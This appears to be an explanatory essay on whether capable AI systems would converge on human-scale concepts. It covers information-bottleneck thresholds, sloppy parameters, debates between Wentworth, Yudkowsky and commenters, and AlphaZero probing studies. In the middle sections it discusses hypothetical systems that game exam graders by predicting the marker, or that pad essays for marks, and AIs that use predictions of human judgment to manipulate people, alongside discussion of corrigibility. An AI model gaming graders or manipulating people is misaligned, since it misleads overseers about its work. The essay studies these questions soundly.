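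Merging the two strong complaints into "uncomfortable" and the two slight ones into "comfortable" gives a one-bit summary. The chance of a call is 0.85 in one group and 0.15 in the other, so the summary carries 0.390 bits about the call. It keeps 96 percent of the available information with half the bits. If every state must go wholly into one group, these two groups are worth having once β exceeds 1/0.390, or about 2.6. Splitting both of them again takes another bit and adds only 0.014 bits of prediction, so it is worthwhile only when β exceeds about 70. A nurse with thirty patients to remember has no reason to make the extra split, but a monitoring system with abundant memory may well have one if every unforeseen call is a serious problem. It would then use four categories instead of the nurse's two.

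The best summary changes little between such thresholds. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derive that it gains a new distinction when β reaches 1/ρ², where ρ is the strongest remaining correlation between the detailed state and the target among cases that the current summary lumps together. In the ward example, ρ² is the share of the variation in calls that the state explains. That share is one half at the start, so the first distinction appears at β = 2. Within the "uncomfortable" group it is only 1/51, so the group splits at β = 51. (Both values are lower than those for all-or-nothing groups because the method can also assign a state to a group with some probability, and so draw a distinction partially.) Wu and Fischer also trained image classifiers at many values of β, on a standard set of photographs with 20 percent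 label noise, and found that accuracy rose in jumps, which correspond to the network starting to tell new classes apart.

Suppose the pharmacy instead wants to use the same four states to predict who will need an anti-sickness drug, and the probabilities are 0.2 for wound pain, 0.9 for strong nausea, 0.1 for slight soreness and 0.8 for slight queasiness. These are the earlier four numbers in another order, so the state again carries 0.405 bits about that need, but the best two groups are now different.

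| Summary | Cost (bits) | Bits about a call | Bits about the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four states | 2 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| strong or slight | 1 | 0.390 | 0.007 |
| wound or stomach | 1 | 0.007 | 0.390 |
| strong pain or slight queasiness, against the other two | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The nurse and the pharmacy would each find the other's categories nearly worthless. Tishby and colleagues make the same point about recorded speech, where the features needed to transcribe it differ from those needed to identify the speaker. But the last row of the table is useless for both purposes, regardless of anyone's preferences. The level of detail an agent uses depends on its budget and purpose, while the statistics of the world determine which levels bring a large gain.

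An agent with a larger budget doesn't always subdivide the old categories. Take four other equally likely states that predict an event with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which together carry 0.280 bits. An agent limited to two labels does best by separating the lower two from the upper two, which keeps 0.189 bits. An agent with three labels does best by giving 0.1 and 0.9 a label each and merging 0.4 with 0.6, which keeps 0.266 bits. Keeping the two-label boundary would preserve only 0.234 bits. The three-label agent therefore can't tell which of the two original categories applies when the state is 0.4 or 0.6, which is half the time. A system with a slightly larger budget than people have could lose a human concept that a system with a much larger budget would still have.

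### Levels that hold over a wide range of budgets

If the gap between two thresholds is very wide, agents with very different resources will use the same grain. This is one sense in which the world could have privileged levels. In the ward, the two groups remain the best summary while β grows about twenty-five-fold. The range is vastly wider for a box of gas that has settled down. Suppose one wants to predict where a particular molecule will be in a second, and each collision multiplies the error in its position by ten. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so ten more decimal digits of precision in the starting data would extend the forecast by only ten collisions, or a few billionths of a second. Beyond that, no other description predicts the position much better than the box's volume, temperature and pressure. Adding detail to these few numbers barely improves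 the forecast until the simulation is almost perfect, so a system far more capable than people would still use the same summary.

Grouping a system's states is only one way to describe it simply. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this state-space compression and distinguishes it from parameter-space compression, in which large-scale behavior depends on only a few combinations of the numbers that govern small-scale behavior. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) found parameter-space compression in two models that physicists understand well.

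The simpler model is a row of sites along which particles hop. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays put or moves to one of the six nearest sites at each step, and all of them equal 1/7. Machta and colleagues computed the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily observations can distinguish slightly different parameter values. Each of its eigenvectors is a combination of parameters. Combinations with large eigenvalues are "stiff" and strongly affect the observations, while those with small eigenvalues are "sloppy" and barely affect them. After one step all seven eigenvalues are equal, because the density of particles at each site depends only on the corresponding parameter. As more steps pass before the observation, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The rate at which particles appear or vanish has the largest eigenvalue, followed by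 the average drift and then the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the particles spread. The remaining combinations affect only finer features of the distribution's shape, which become harder and harder to measure.

Comparing two hopping rules shows why. Under the rule with seven equal probabilities, the average displacement per step is zero and the variance is 4. A particle that always jumps exactly two sites, left or right with equal chance, has the same average and variance. The rules can be told apart after one step. After 100 steps, both give a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 20 sites, and the share of particles in each block of 20 sites differs by less than one percentage point between the rules. Any observer, human or not, who sees only these late, coarse counts can learn the drift and the diffusion constant but very little else.

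The other model is a magnet, a 64-by-64 grid of spins that each point up or down. Its 13 parameters are an outside magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. Machta and colleagues set it at its critical temperature and thinned out the observed sites in steps, keeping half of them, then a quarter, and so on. Two combinations of parameters, which correspond to the outside field and the distance from the critical temperature, stayed almost as easy to measure. The others became harder to measure by a regular factor at each step. At this temperature, the magnet's states have no gap between levels, but its parameter combinations separate clearly into two that matter at large scales and others that don't.

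These results support privileged levels only for observers whose measurements are coarse enough. When every site is observed at every step, neither model has a marked ordering of this kind, although two parameter combinations already stand out in the magnet. Machta and colleagues add that experimenters who measure parameters one at a time should not expect such an ordering either. The compression comes from the ratio between the scale of the mechanism and the scale of the observations. The observer does not choose which combinations survive at a given ratio, but the observer's senses and instruments help set that ratio.

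*Information geometry for multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) collects models of power grids, circadian clocks, cell signaling and many other systems. The eigenvalues typically range over many orders of magnitude and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The wide range explains why simple models work, but the even spacing leaves no obvious point at which a simple description should stop. If each combination of parameters has an eigenvalue ten times smaller than the last, an observer needs ten times as much data to measure it equally well, so one with a million times as much data can measure six more combinations. Changing the units of some parameters also changes the eigenvalues, although Quinn and colleagues show that measuring how widely the model's predictions range avoids this problem.

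One method finds simpler models by pushing parameters to extreme values until they stop mattering. In a sum of two decaying exponentials, for example, one term can decay so fast that it vanishes, or the two rates can become equal. Either change leaves a model with one parameter. Applied to large models from biology and engineering, the method produced the same simplifications that experienced scientists had made. This is some evidence that good simplifications don't depend on who looks for them, but it is limited because people had already chosen the variables of the full models and the quantities to predict.

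### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has promoted a different criterion, which selects a level of description by its causal structure, without reference to a budget. It favors the level with the highest effective information, which is the number of bits that a system's next state provides about its present state when the present state is set uniformly at random.

Consider a system with four states. Each of the first three leads to one of those three at random, and the fourth always leads back to itself. If we set the system to each of the four states equally often, the next state shows only whether we had set it to the fourth, which gives 0.81 bits of information. Now merge the first three states into a block A and call the fourth B. A always leads back to A and B to B, so if we set the system to each equally often, the next state gives a full bit. The coarse description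 scores higher than the fine one because it ignores differences that have no effect on what happens next.

The objection is that the coarse description scores higher only because each level gets its own even distribution over interventions. Choosing A and B equally often means choosing the fourth fine state half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. With these frequencies, the fine description also scores exactly one bit. In general, when both descriptions use the same distribution, the coarse one can't score higher, because merging states never adds information.

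One could instead use the interventions an agent can actually carry out, weighted by realistic frequencies. That would make the criterion more meaningful, but the preferred level would then depend on the agent, as it does for the two kinds of campaign in the election example. Effective information can still help compare candidate descriptions by identifying coarse ones with clean dynamics, but it doesn't provide a neutral way to decide which level a system with greater powers than ours should use.

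### Dependence on senses and goals

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) records a conversation in which Martín Soto asks Wentworth whether pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of a single particle might have no use for it. Wentworth replies that the usual variables are still the right summary in that case, because pressure, temperature and volume carry nearly all the information that earlier data about the gas can give about the particle's position much later. He allows an exception for quantities such as the tenth most significant bit of the position, about which no feasible data give any information, so an agent that cared only about such a quantity would have nothing to summarize.

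Soto objects that pressure and the particle's position divide the possible arrangements of the gas in different ways, and that knowing one may give no information about the other. Wentworth answers that an agent's observations determine which divisions it can track, and that it can only choose to discard some of that information. For a gas, the limited precision of the observations already singles out pressure, temperature and volume.

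This is a good answer to the claim that goals can make any concept natural. It also makes the natural summary depend on the agent's observations, so two observers whose instruments draw different distinctions may end up with different summaries, which is the conclusion in Soto's title. How much this matters depends on the system. Collisions in a gas at rest are so chaotic that better instruments don't improve predictions unless they are nearly perfect, so observers with very different senses will agree on a summary. For a patient on a ward, a blood test that the nurses lack would add distinctions that improve predictions for days. Human-scale concepts in medicine, law or friendship are more like the ward case, because they concern systems in which many details last and continue to affect what happens.

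Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis have used a toy game that isolates the role of goals. Two systems see the same six-by-six grid of black and white squares, and each can change the color of a square. The first earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The second earns points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle. If both must keep their programs short, the first will need the categories "top" and "bottom", and the second will need "rim" and "middle". Each half of the grid has ten rim squares and eight middle squares, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it lies on the rim. The two systems' categories are therefore unrelated, even though their senses, surroundings and memory are the same.

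The example is sound, but the grid starts out random, so no part of it predicts any other part. It therefore has no natural latents for the systems to share, and their goals are the only reason to group the squares. Goals have less influence where the world has strong regularities. The ward table is an intermediate case, because two groupings are highly predictive there and the agent's purpose selects one of them. This suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis that survives the objection: the world offers a limited set of useful abstractions, and each mind uses some of them. Wu and Fischer's thresholds are consistent with this version, because new distinctions appear one by one at points that the data determine, although those points change with the target. Even a fixed set of abstractions would not ensure that a system uses the same ones as people.

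### Whether physics itself has natural levels

Some critics argue that even thermodynamics, the best case for natural abstractions, depends on choices that the physical system doesn't determine. Boltzmann entropy counts the microscopic arrangements that fit a macroscopic description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so one can count arrangements only after dividing the possible values into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't fix their size. Halving the cell width along each of a molecule's six position and velocity coordinates adds six bits per molecule to the entropy.

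This choice is harmless because it adds the same amount to the entropy of every state, and that amount cancels when states are compared. A gas that doubles its volume at constant temperature gains one bit of entropy per molecule, however small the cells are. The choice of macroscopic variables matters more. When a partition between equal amounts of two gases at the same temperature and pressure is removed and the gases mix, the entropy rises by one bit per molecule for an observer who can tell them apart, but doesn't change for one who can't. Both observers predict their own measurements correctly, but only the first could use the mixing to do work. Entropy here depends on which differences an observer can detect and use.

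The critics' other argument is that a fine theory often does not turn gradually into the coarse one as some quantity, such as the wavelength of light, goes to zero. In these cases the limit is singular, meaning that the behavior close to the limit differs in kind from the behavior at the limit. The bright curves that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool are an example. The theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness at such a curve, while the wave theory predicts finite brightness and a pattern of fringes alongside the curve. For the simplest kind of bright curve, cutting the wavelength to an eighth doubles the peak brightness and shrinks the fringes to a quarter of their width, but no wavelength above zero makes them disappear. Describing the fringes takes concepts from both theories. If the physical world is a patchwork of such theories, a system that models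 many scales need not arrive at one unified set of concepts.

The total light falling on a coin-sized patch of the pool floor approaches the value that ray theory gives, even though the brightness at a single point on a bright curve does not. Whether two theories agree in the limit therefore depends on how finely one measures. Quinn and colleagues compare theories by their predictions for a chosen set of measurements, so they can treat classical physics as an edge of a fuller theory, with one fewer constant of nature. Singular limits imply that the concept of a ray has borders, near which a translation map from the finer model would start to fail, but they give no reason to think that a wave model lacks the concept. People seldom notice these borders when the finer effects are too small to see.

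### Larger and smaller regions

Defenders of natural latents answer the worry that there are too many abstractions to choose from by arguing that different latents are natural over regions of very different sizes. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a summary of the properties that dogs share is a natural latent between individual dogs, and it leaves out the details of any one dog. The same holds for cats, and what all cats share matters wherever there are cats, which is much of the Earth's surface. The genome of a single cat is a natural latent over that cat's cells, but it matters only in one small place for a few years. An agent that doesn't know where it will be or what it will have to do is more likely to need the widespread latent, though an agent that lives with a particular cat has a reason to learn about that cat too.

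The reply partly explains the choice of grain. An agent attends to a region and to some division of it into parts, and the statistics of that region then determine the natural latent, if there is one. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose among all conceivable ways of grouping states. Since the translation theorems cover agents that attend to the same parts of the world and make the same predictions about them, differences in grain between people and a more capable system would come mainly from differences in what each attends to and how finely each observes it.

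The size of the region works less well as a rule for deciding what to attend to. The properties common to a widespread species of soil bacterium extend over continents and many millions of years, but hardly anyone needs a concept for them. Ranking by size would put them far above the comfort of one patient, which matters in one bed for one afternoon. Even within a single kind of thing, the widely shared features aren't always the important ones. A mouse's safety depends on where one particular cat is tonight, and an ecologist may care more about the combined effect of all cats on songbirds than about any feature the cats share.

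The reply allows for this, since it lets an agent's circumstances override the ranking. But most of the concepts people want a system to respect are exceptions like this. Persons, families, promises and hospitals occupy small regions that matter to people because people live in them, have bodies of a certain size and depend on one another. The structure of the world may well determine which concepts are available in those regions, but it doesn't give a system with other needs and finer instruments a reason to look there. Any such reason has to come from the system's tasks or its dealings with people.

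## Would a more capable system have reason to use human-scale concepts?

A system that works among people has to predict what they will do, take instructions from them and answer their questions. In a thought experiment by Wentworth, a system does all of this without human concepts, even though the tasks may seem to require them. The thought experiment comes from the discussion of his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), which compares his expectations with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

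The system in the thought experiment models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic objects of particle physics. Its model contains simulated people, because people are made of those fields. Human concepts can therefore be defined in the model. For example, the state of the fields in and around a patient's bed determines whether the patient is comfortable. But the system doesn't use concepts like "patient" or "comfortable" in its reasoning. Anyone who wanted to give it a goal about patients would have to specify the goal entirely in terms of fields.

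Wentworth offers this as a limiting case and doesn't expect a real AI to work this way. He uses it to argue that a system could be highly capable, and able to reason about and deal with people, without using any human concepts. Whether a realistic system would come close to this case depends on what it gains or loses by using human concepts.

### Limited computation and bandwidth

The quantum-field system needs an impractical amount of computation. A full quantum description of 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A human body has nearly 10^28 atoms. A quantum computer could hold such a state without writing out the numbers, but it would need roughly as many parts as the thing it simulates. It would also have to be given the starting state, which no instrument can measure in a living person.

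Any real system must leave out almost all detail and keep a summary. Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless small summaries were often good enough. An AI with limited resources would benefit from such summaries for the same reason scientists do.

This argument rules out quantum fields as the system's units, but it doesn't single out the human ones. A system with a thousand times the computing power of a brain is still very limited, but like the monitoring system in the ward example, it might have reason to use different categories from a nurse's.

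Limited communication between a system's parts is another reason to use coarse concepts. Suppose a hospital system has a monitor at each of thirty beds and a scheduler that decides where to send nurses. Each monitor can distinguish the four states from the ward example, but the scheduler can receive only 30 bits in total. An exact report takes two bits, so the scheduler could get exact reports on only fifteen patients. These would carry 15 × 0.405, or about 6.1 bits, of information about who will call a nurse within the hour. If every monitor instead sends one bit, for "comfortable" or "uncomfortable", the scheduler gets 30 × 0.390, or 11.7 bits, which is nearly twice as much. So a system that records the world in much finer detail than people do may still pass something like a human concept between its parts. Which concept it passes depends on how much the channel can carry and, as with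 the nurse and the pharmacy, on the task.

### Predicting people who use the concepts

People act on their own concepts. A patient presses the call button because she feels uncomfortable, a nurse writes "comfortable" on the chart, and a doctor who reads the chart cancels a painkiller. The concept of comfort may classify bodily states poorly, but it helps cause these events, so a system that has to predict them benefits from representing it. Money, marriage and national borders depend even more on what people take them to be.

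A comment on Wentworth's post applies this argument to values. Predicting people by treating them as if they pursue certain goals takes little computation, so an efficient model of anything that people strongly influence should include their values as fairly explicit variables. Another reader objected that people profess values quite different from the ones they act on. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would have reason to represent the professed values too, because people use them to model themselves. He compared this to predicting students' errors on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer.

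The first theorem on natural latents gives this some support. If the system expects that it could infer the nurse's judgment from either what she writes or what she does next, any latent in its model that mediates between the two must determine that judgment. The theorem applies to the nurse's judgment of the patient, even when she is mistaken, but it doesn't establish whether the model has a variable for the patient's actual comfort.

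David Jilk argues that a system whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not read our books or equations. It would have to rebuild science from its own experiments, which take time however fast the system computes, so Jilk concludes that it would take decades or longer to become dangerous. He also concludes that a system that shared enough of our concepts to learn from our books could come to understand our values, though he grants that understanding them would not make it act on them.

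The quantum-field system avoids this dilemma because it can predict what people will do without reading anything. A system with realistic limits could not, and much of what it can easily learn about the world is already described in human terms.

### Lower prediction error may need other variables

Efficiency can also count against human concepts. A commenter on the post who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis argues that people's picture of the world has some prediction error and that a powerful AI will aim for much less. Beyond some point, it can reduce the error further only by switching to different variables. All sufficiently accurate models would then differ greatly from ours, either because they are simple in a different way or because they are very complex. The commenter still expects very powerful systems to converge on similar models, so on this view Wentworth is right that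 such systems converge but wrong that the summaries they share are human concepts.

Medicine has gone through a change of this kind. Doctors once treated dropsy, a swelling of the body with fluid, as a disease. Modern medicine attributes it to failure of the heart, kidneys or liver, among other causes. Suppose that half of the patients with dropsy have a heart condition and half a kidney condition, and that a drug helps 80 percent of the heart patients and 10 percent of the kidney patients. A doctor who knows only that a patient has dropsy does best to predict that the drug won't help, and is wrong 45 percent of the time. A doctor who knows the cause is wrong for 20 percent of the heart patients and 10 percent of the kidney patients, or 15 percent overall. She will also group kidney patients who have no swelling with those who do, so her categories don't simply subdivide dropsy. She can still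 work out from what she knows whether someone has dropsy, but the concept no longer guides her treatment.

Better prediction doesn't always displace a concept in this way. Relativity is more accurate than Newton's mechanics, but it changes the calculated momentum of a car at 108 kilometres per hour by only about five parts in a million billion. The commenter ozziegooen notes that physicists still solve ordinary mechanics problems without relativity. The argument from prediction error applies to concepts that leave a lot of avoidable error, as dropsy did, and has little force for concepts that are nearly closed. Nobody knows how much of the error is avoidable for "comfortable", "honest" or "fair".

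The commenter who makes the argument also expects powerful AIs to understand people very well. A four-year-old might think that the government does bad things because it has evil people in it, and that replacing them with good people would fix it. An adult can understand this theory and predict what the child will say next, but would never use the theory to reform a government. Much of what people say they want might make sense only within a model that the AI regards the way the adult regards the child's theory.

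### Predicting a reaction without the meaning

Wentworth argues, as devil's advocate, that a system may not need the meanings of people's words even to talk to them. A system with the quantum simulator can work out what would follow from each sound its loudspeaker could make, then produce the one that leads to its goal. He gives the example of an exam. Exam-preparation services already advise students to guess which answer the graders will accept, and a powerful enough system could treat the grader as a physical object and predict the mark directly. If the answer key wrongly has 7 instead of 8, this system writes 7, but wherever the key is right, its answers match those of a student who understands the subject.

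In Wentworth's view, an objective always ultimately depends on some physical outcome or signal, and the simulator predicts these better than human concepts do. The system would therefore have no incentive to switch to human concepts, even if it could.

However, this assumes unlimited computation for simulation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 strings of twenty words, and no real system could simulate a listener's reaction to each of them. It would need a way to discard nearly all the candidates before simulating the rest, and sorting sentences by what they mean to the listener is an efficient way to do that. So even a very good predictor of people may need something like meaning to search for what to say.

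Weak systems can also bypass meaning. If graders tend to give long essays high marks, a system that understands little can raise its marks by padding its essays. Representing what a sentence means may therefore be most useful to systems between these extremes, which can do better than relying on surface cues but can't simulate the listener. That range could extend far beyond human ability, since simulating a brain particle by particle takes so much computation.

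### Yudkowsky's graded view

In his post, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky stems from the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky called an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth writes that if this were true, a 99 percent probability of doom would be reasonable, because neither human values nor instructions would have a reliable counterpart in the system. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right about this.

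In the most extreme version of the worry, a faithful translation of human concepts would be too long to fit in the system. Wentworth considers this oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that the translation is long, so people would have to specify it very precisely to instill it. Picking out one variable from a million takes about 20 bits of information, but picking out a translation that is a million bits long in the system's terms could take about a million. A person's yes-or-no judgment supplies at most one bit.

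Yudkowsky replied with a more graded view. For the "purely predictive aspects of the natural world", he expects an AI's ontology to have some noticeable agreement with ours, and he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in it. He expects less agreement on concepts that concern affordances (the actions that things make possible) and the system's own actions. Stephen Fowler adds that an AI will have completely different sensors and actuators from a person. For example, "within reach" is a useful category for someone with arms, but a system that acts through a computer network might instead sort things by how quickly it can send them a signal.

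Yudkowsky expects human and AI concepts to differ most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend partly on the mind that holds them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease depends on how much effort a human mind has to make, though people tend to think of it as a property of the text or problem. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict something at all. Yudkowsky allows that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. But he considers human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, to be heavily reflective.

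The line between reflective concepts and others isn't sharp. One commenter lists "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Martin Randall disagrees about "marriage", because after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest may say the couple was never married while other people say they were. Randall also notes that the graded view is far from the 2022 list, but he cautions against assuming that either text perfectly expresses Yudkowsky's beliefs.

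A more basic objection is that a reflective concept becomes an ordinary one if you name the mind it depends on. "Easy to understand" becomes "easy for an adult human to understand", which is a fact about people that anyone can study. Ebenezer Dukakis expects that a person who met an intelligent alien species could learn to predict what it finds easy and what it values, without using the mental processes people use to reflect on themselves.

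Wentworth made a similar argument when he returned to the exchange about a year and a half later. He thinks "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for predicting humans, even for a nonhuman mind, though he isn't confident of this. But he finds it obvious that an AI would not use the concept internally the way a person does. For a person, how easy a page is to understand determines how long she spends on it and when she gives up. An AI could use the same variable to predict which pages she will skip, without it affecting how the AI itself reads. Wentworth concludes that human intuition is a poor guide to what the AI will do with such concepts. People could still rely on these concepts for alignment, provided they don't expect the AI to care about them just because it has them.

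He also doubts that this matters much for the first things he would want from a strong AI, which are mostly hard science and engineering. He now suspects that corrigibility is not a reflective concept. Yudkowsky approaches corrigibility indirectly, by asking how an AI that knows it is prone to error would want another AI it builds to behave. Wentworth replies that this question is reflective, but that the behavior it identifies may not be, and that someone might find a more direct description of it.

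### Whether answering in human terms is enough

A capable system's own concepts might not matter if it can answer any question about what people mean. This is the position of ozziegooen, who asks what such a system would be unable to do. For example, someone could tell it to optimize a company in a way that people would accept after much deliberation. Wentworth replies that the system holds the goal in its own ontology, so it can do very well by its own understanding of the goal and badly by ours. In unfamiliar situations, its notions of the "company" and of people "accepting" something may be quite different from ours.

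In that case, ozziegooen answers, people can specify that they mean these terms as humans understand them. The system could accurately predict whether a human would count something as part of the company. It could also keep people around and consult them when in doubt. But the system would have to represent this added instruction too, and according to another reply in the thread, its predictions stay tied to human judgment only while there are people to predict.

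Dukakis thinks training would solve much of this problem. Training on huge amounts of English text strongly pushes a system to develop a good "translation layer" between its internal ontology and English, and a preference for simple solutions would push the ontology toward that of an English speaker. Even the quantum-field system would have had constant practice at inferring a philosopher's opinions from the fields, because it would need them to predict the philosopher's next word. Dukakis also argues that the example fits poorly with Wentworth's extreme scenario, in which the translation is too long for the system to hold. A system that routinely simulates whole people has room for the translation, and could ask a simulated philosopher for advice.

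There may also be no single correct description of a person's goals for the system to find, which would make the ability to answer in human terms less useful. One comment compares people to a thermostat, which can be described as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees. In normal operation, all these descriptions fit equally well. An AI might likewise interact with people successfully without settling which description of their goals is right. Someone objected that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that rule out some hypothetical situations and require others. Charlie Steiner replied that a person's goals are still hard to determine. For example, if a man wants to survive but drives every day, either the driving is a mistake or survival was never quite his goal.

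Even so, both sides mostly agree that a powerful AI could predict how people would judge an outcome. They disagree about what follows. The commenter who made the argument from prediction error distinguishes the ability to predict how things score in human terms from the goal of choosing things that score high. Most capable systems would acquire the ability, because it helps them forecast people, perform well in training or manipulate someone, but having the ability doesn't give them the goal. The commenter knows, for example, that a neighbor would be delighted to receive $10,000, but the neighbor can't make the commenter want to hand it over. According to ozziegooen, a request in plain language can connect the ability to the goal. The other side thinks that someone has to build this connection inside the system, in variables that people may not understand. Another commenter, the gears to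 ascension, agrees that a system able to simulate a brain could in principle decode human concepts from it, but thinks the difficulty is writing that demand into the mathematics that defines the system.

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed less about alien concepts than about whether machine learning can robustly direct an AI toward a goal its builders intend. Yudkowsky doubts that it can do this for any goal, even if a reasonably short translation of that goal exists during training. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve this either. He puts his hopes in other methods, such as finding the process a system uses to search for plans and redirecting it toward a concept the system already has.

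## Do systems that outperform people keep human concepts?

The dispute over alien concepts is partly about how a system's concepts change as it improves, which researchers can partly observe in existing systems. One conjecture is that concepts become more human-like as capability increases, then less so. On this view, a weak system lacks the data or computing power to form human-like concepts and relies on crude cues. A system near human ability faces limits similar to ours, so the best summaries it can form resemble the ones people use. A much stronger system can form more accurate concepts that people never did, much as physicists moved from classical to quantum mechanics. A strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that concepts become more human-like at first, but it doesn't predict the later decline.

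A good test would train the same kind of system to many levels of ability, some below human level and some above, and look for the same human concepts at each level. Most networks are poor subjects because they learn from text or labels that people wrote, so any human concepts in them may come from the data. DeepMind's AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It also plays far better than any person.

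### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position, processes it in 20 layers of 16,384 values each, and outputs a probability for every move and an expected result for the game. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network alone, at every layer and at many points during a million training steps.

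"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" treats a concept as a function that gives each position a number. Many of its concepts come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a probe, a linear map that predicts the concept's value from the layer's values, and penalized it for using many of them. The probes were fitted on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and most were then tested on 30,000 new ones. A score of 1 means a probe always gives the right value, and a score of 0 means it does no better than guessing the average. Probes fitted to the raw board and to an untrained network served as baselines, so a score above theirs reflects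 something the network learned.

Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the scores rose quickly over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021 preprint) reports that, from 64,000 steps on, the score for one of the most complex concepts, Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. The probe's typical error was therefore less than half the normal spread of the assessments. The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move kept rising through the whole network.

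AlphaZero was also getting much stronger during this period. In 100-game matches, the version at 32,000 training steps won every game against the version at 16,000, but won one and lost 79 against the version at 64,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reviewed these games before seeing the other results and described the differences in ordinary chess terms. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, and the version at 32,000 underestimated attacks on its king. So over this range, human concepts became easier to find as play improved. The matches were between versions of AlphaZero, so they don't show when it overtook people.

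A few concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network later in training. As AlphaZero grew stronger, the match between its network and Stockfish's formula for threats first rose and then fell. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became less readable from the later layers. (The preprint labels this plot "imbalance", a related Stockfish score.) A probe could still read each player's piece count at every layer, so the drop concerns Stockfish's estimate of what the pieces are worth in a particular position.

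McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use such information in its early layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero might also recognize the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently. Suppose Stockfish's score adds two kinds of threat with equal weight, while a late layer of AlphaZero keeps only a total in which the second kind counts five times as much as the first. If the two kinds vary independently and by the same amount, the best possible probe score is 36/52, or about 0.69, even though both programs identify the same threats.

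In twelve of the probe's most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's overall assessment, the probe favored White more than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. McGrath and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges, so its formula doesn't need to account for the recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. If they are right, the two programs would represent these positions differently even if they were equally strong.

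McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the concepts, to see how the concepts relate to its decisions. The weights for the pieces approached the values that chess books teach after about 128,000 training steps. Material began to matter early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Imbalance had almost no weight and could not be read from the last of the 20 layers. This method links concepts to behavior more closely than a probe does, but the link is still a correlation, so the network could be using something that accompanies king safety in ordinary games rather than king safety itself.

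The concepts are also difficult to test by intervention. If a queen is pinned in front of its king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so changing one concept changes another. Editing the network's internal values instead might put it in a state that no real position produces. The evidence for recoverability is also incomplete because the probes were trained and tested on positions from human games, and they may fail on some positions from AlphaZero's own games. Much of AlphaZero's strength also comes from its search, which the probes don't examine.

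A second AlphaZero training run produced similar patterns of concept learning, but move preferences can still differ between runs. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two runs put more than 85 percent of their probability on one reply, and the other two put more than 88 percent on the other. Independent runs may converge on the concepts that improve play and still prefer different moves when those moves are equally good.

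### Concepts absent from human games

Probes can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero's later layers without using human labels, but most of these patterns remained unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

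Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's values. AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects inferior ones. For each such choice, the method finds the sparsest direction along which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. It can also look for the reverse, where the plan is to avoid something. To concentrate on advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one would be expected to take about 61 percent of the points in a match.

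Most of the resulting directions were useless, so the researchers first filtered out concepts that could not be taught. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then filtered for novelty by comparing how well they could reconstruct a concept's direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates.

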